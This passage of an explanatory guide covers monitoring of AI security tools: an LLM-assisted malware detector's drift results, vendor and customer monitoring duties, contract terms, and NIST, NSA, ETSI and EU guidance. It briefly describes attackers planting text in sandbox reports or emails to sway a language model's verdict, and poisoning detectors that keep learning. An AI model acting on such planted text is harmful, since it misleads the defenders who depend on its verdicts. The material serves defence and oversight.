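Trident, which takes a majority vote among a static model, behavioural rules and a language model, relies less on live answers from the language model. Saul and colleagues had Gemini write 13,998 rules from the sandbox reports of 4,307 malicious programs. They kept the 8,648 that matched no harmless program in the training data and passed some technical checks. Many rules described the same behaviour, so they combined them into 2,396 groups. The rules classify a program as malicious if it matches more than six groups, harmless if it matches none, and uncertain if it matches one to six. Trident asks Gemini for a verdict only when the rules and the static model disagree.

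The rules stay the same when Google changes Gemini, so a team needs to replay only the live verdicts. The team can also test each rule before using it.

Saul and colleagues trained the system on programs that first appeared by September 2019 and tested it on programs from the following 12 months. They used the first of those months to choose settings. The table gives averages over the period.

| System | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
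|---|---|---|
| Static model, never updated | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static model, updated monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Rules, with Gemini for uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident, never updated | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The averages don't show the effect of drift. Over the year, the unchanged static model's F1 score fell from about 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's ended where it began. The static model missed less than 5% of malware from known families in each of the first nine months, but about 15% in the last month. The rules with Gemini missed between 3% and 7% throughout. Malware's appearance is easier to change than its behaviour, which probably explains much of the difference.

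Gemini's training data is several years newer than these programs, so Gemini may have already learned about some of them. To check, Saul and colleagues made new rules from 2026 malware and tested them on 589 other malicious programs from that year. The rules caught 93.9%, almost the same as the 94.2% caught in the older data. This makes prior knowledge a less likely explanation for the earlier result. But the researchers had no harmless programs from 2026, so they couldn't measure false positives. The new rules also came from the same year as the test files, so the test didn't measure how well the rules would resist drift.

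Trident also needs a slow sandbox run for every program. The rules mostly missed programs that crashed or did little in the sandbox, and for those the system depends heavily on the static model. A sandbox report can include file names and commands that the malware's author chose, so it gives an attacker another place to put text for the language model.

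## Who monitors a purchased tool, and what official guidance asks

Most organisations buy their detectors, so the people who can change the model don't work for the organisation its mistakes affect. The vendor can run most pre-release checks. The customer can better judge whether the tool works on its own mail, computers and staff, but often depends on the vendor for the records it needs to do so.

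### What each side can see

| | Vendor | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | Model versions, training data, default thresholds, results across customers | Local errors, business context, complaints, attacks discovered later |
| Often can't see | Whether unusual activity was legitimate; misses that nobody reports | Training data, the reason for a score, when the model changed |
| Can run | Regression sets, shadow running, poisoning checks, searches for probing | Seeded tests, blind reviews, samples of passed items, comparisons of error rates between groups |

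A serious fault at one customer can go unnoticed in a vendor's totals. Suppose an email vendor has 10,000 customers, each receiving 5,000 harmless messages a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the filter wrongly blocks about 50,000 messages a day, or five per customer. If an update makes it wrongly block another 100 a day at one law firm, that firm's count rises from five to 105, but the vendor's total rises by only 0.2%, less than it typically varies by chance.

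The vendor can spot a thinly spread campaign more easily than any single customer can. If one phishing email gets through at each of 300 customers, each customer sees an isolated miss, while the vendor could recognise a campaign. But the vendor relies on customers to report the emails, and if only 5% do, it has 15 examples instead of 300.

Customers also change how a tool behaves when they set thresholds, add exceptions and save lessons for triage assistants. The vendor may not know why a customer made these changes, so the customer needs its own record of them. Without one, it may blame the vendor's model for attacks that its own exceptions let through.

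### Terms to agree before buying

| Term | What to ask for | What the customer can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Version notices | The time and type of every change to the model, rules, default thresholds or any outside language model | Match a jump in errors to an update |
| Access to scores | The score, threshold and version for every item, including those the tool passed | Sample near misses and run drift tests on its own data |
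| Incident reports | Start and end times, the cause and a list of the customer's affected items | Release wrongly blocked items and rescan missed ones |
| Export of verdicts | Every verdict, action and later correction, in a format other software can read | Compare tools, and keep the history after changing vendor |
| Alert-only mode | A way to stop automatic blocking without removing the tool | Restore service while the vendor finds the fault |

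Version notices help most when something goes wrong suddenly. If false alerts double at 14:10 and the vendor's log shows an update at 14:00, the update is the first thing to investigate. A vendor responding to new attacks several times a day can't practically give advance notice of every rule change, but it could log each one within minutes. The contract should also state whether "version" includes rules, because the CrowdStrike outage came from a rule update.

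Scores for items the tool let through matter because missed attacks are among them. Keeping a 200-byte record for each of 5,000 daily messages takes one megabyte a day, so storage is a poor reason to keep only the alerts. The Proofpoint case showed that scores belong in a log with restricted access, not in message headers.

Alert-only mode lets attacks through along with legitimate mail, and an attacker who takes over an administrator's account could turn it on. The customer can reduce both risks by requiring a second person's approval, setting an expiry time and, where the tool allows it, switching off only the category of blocking that has failed.

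A large bank can probably negotiate these terms, but a ten-person firm will have to take the vendor's standard contract. The firm can still compare vendors' terms before buying, send a few seeded tests each month and look through its quarantine folder.

### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) collects practitioners' accounts of problems like these. It records gaps and open questions but does not prescribe methods.

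NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from 87 papers by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table apply these categories to security tools.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | A filter misses a new kind of phishing |
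| Operational | Is the service consistent? | A language-model supplier has an outage |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and its output good? | Analysts can't tell why an assistant closed an alert |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Hidden text in an email changes the verdict |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | A tool deletes logs too early |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | One vendor's error blocks mail at thousands of organisations |

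On drift, participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, how to set the baseline, and how much change should lead to action. These questions are harder to answer for a purchased tool, because the customer may have only the right answers and the vendor only the model's scores.

Participants also had trouble keeping logs when a system's parts ran in different places. A triage verdict might leave one record with the email provider, another with the assistant's vendor and a third with the company that runs the language model. If the records don't share a case number, somebody has to match them by time, which is unreliable when hundreds of alerts arrive in an hour. Asking all three companies to log the same case number would solve much of this.

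Information sharing fails for legal and commercial reasons as well. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and vendors may have promised business customers not to share their data. Participants also saw little incentive to report incidents. Some of these obstacles are avoidable, since a customer can often report a false positive by sending the file's fingerprint, its score and the model version instead of the file itself.

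Participants did not settle how often to monitor. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether the timing should depend on the calendar, on events or on both. For a security tool, using both seems reasonable, with seeded tests every day, a review of closed alerts every month, and extra checks after each update or discovered miss. Participants also left open who should monitor a system and who should fix the problems found, both of which a contract has to specify.

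These findings show what practitioners worry about, but not how common each problem is. The participants were not a random sample. At the largest workshop, with 157 people, about 84 identified as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, and some chose more than one role. The work also focuses on generative AI, so it applies more to triage assistants than to malware classifiers. The only difficulty it lists under security is detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI system, and it contains little about evasion or poisoning of detectors.

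### The joint guidance of May 2025

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with two other US agencies and the national cybersecurity centres of the UK, Australia and New Zealand. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its recommendations are not legally binding in themselves.

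NSA and its partners recommend monitoring a system's inputs and outputs, comparing new data with the training data, and updating the model regularly, at intervals that depend on the application. They also recommend retesting the system whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. The same rule would be sensible for the lessons that analysts save in triage assistants.

The speed of a change can help a security team decide what to check first, but it can't identify the cause. NSA and its partners say that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and that abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This advice could mislead a team because their own examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres and a merger that changes how staff use files, and both can happen overnight. Attackers can also work slowly, like the account thief in the earlier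 example who increased downloads by 5% a day.

The agencies also suggest that buyers consider requiring a model's provider to certify formally that it knows of no compromised data in its systems. This gives the provider a reason to check for compromised data, and it may help the buyer in a later dispute. The certificate is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because a provider could honestly sign it without knowing that its data had been compromised.

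### NIST's draft profile for AI and cybersecurity

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the contract terms above. It adds advice on AI to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks. One of the profile's three parts covers using AI for defence.

| Subject | Suggestion in the draft |
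|---|---|
| Contracts | Require vendors to disclose the scope of the model and its data, and to support customers during incidents |
| Suppliers | Continuously monitor the models, data and interfaces they provide |
| Performance | Measure precision, recall and how often people override the tool |
| Logs | Record requests, responses and whether the responses followed policy |
| Findings | Share them with their context and confidence scores |
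| Recovery | Decide in advance what will lead to a rollback |

The list is useful for a buyer, but the draft does not explain how to find missed attacks, which is the hard part of calculating recall (the detection rate). The override rate can also fall because analysts have stopped checking the tool's answers.

Megas and colleagues also warn about tools that keep learning from daily activity. An attacker who can repeatedly set off an alarm without disrupting the network may teach the model that the alarm is false, so that the tool does not raise it during a real attack. They suggest preventing such learning or checking the data before the tool learns from it. A customer can do neither unless the vendor discloses that the tool learns this way.

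The text is still a preliminary draft, published in December 2025. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026 and held three more working sessions in April and May. In November 2026 the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". Organisations can use the draft as a checklist, but details may change.

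### European standards and law

EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards organisation ETSI, covers the security of AI systems. It is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. Under the standard, operators should log what an AI system and its users do, and look for unexpected behaviour over time, including behaviour caused by drift or poisoning. A customer could make these practices binding on a vendor by writing them into the contract.

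The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main monitoring duties cover systems it classes as high-risk. Once those duties take effect, the provider of such a system must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and report serious incidents to the authorities. The organisation using the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions, report risks and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

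Most malware scanners and email filters probably fall outside the Act's high-risk class. The Act treats AI safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Insider-threat tools are less clear, because the Act's high-risk uses include monitoring and evaluating how employees behave. A company that buys one needs legal advice on whether its use is high-risk.

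### Why monitoring alerts can go unread

This monitoring produces more alerts for people who already have too many. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21, who reported many false alarms, mostly from legitimate activity. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, few of whom treated resistance to attack as a key factor in choosing a tool. Both studies are small and predate the current triage assistants, so they are better evidence of how analysts came to distrust alerts than of how many alerts go unread today.

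The more recent workshops suggest the problem extends to monitoring. One participant quoted by Rao and colleagues expected people to ignore automatic requests for feedback, or to answer only when they were unhappy. Others mentioned the cost of human review and the difficulty of hiring people qualified to oversee it.

Drift alarms have the same base-rate problem as attack alerts. The ten false alarms a day in the earlier example of 200 drift tests add up to 3,650 a year. If the tool suffered six real losses of accuracy in that time and each set off one alarm, only about one alarm in 600 would reflect a real loss, so an analyst who learned to dismiss them would nearly always be right. Investigating them at half an hour each would take five hours a day.

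The team can reserve immediate alerts for signals that usually indicate harm and put the rest in a weekly list. Suppose it sends 20 seeded tests a day through a tool that normally catches 95% of them, and alerts someone when the tool misses at least five. Chance would cause about one false alarm a year. If the detection rate fell to 50%, the alert would almost certainly come the same day, but if it fell only to 85%, the alert would take about six days on average. Attacks unlike the seeded tests would not trigger the alert, so somebody still has to read the weekly list.

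It also helps to send these alarms to a named person rather than to the queue of attack alerts, where incidents that look more urgent can delay a response. That person needs the authority to call the vendor or switch off automatic blocking. Once a month, the team can send a test alarm through the same channel and time the response to estimate how long a real alarm would wait.
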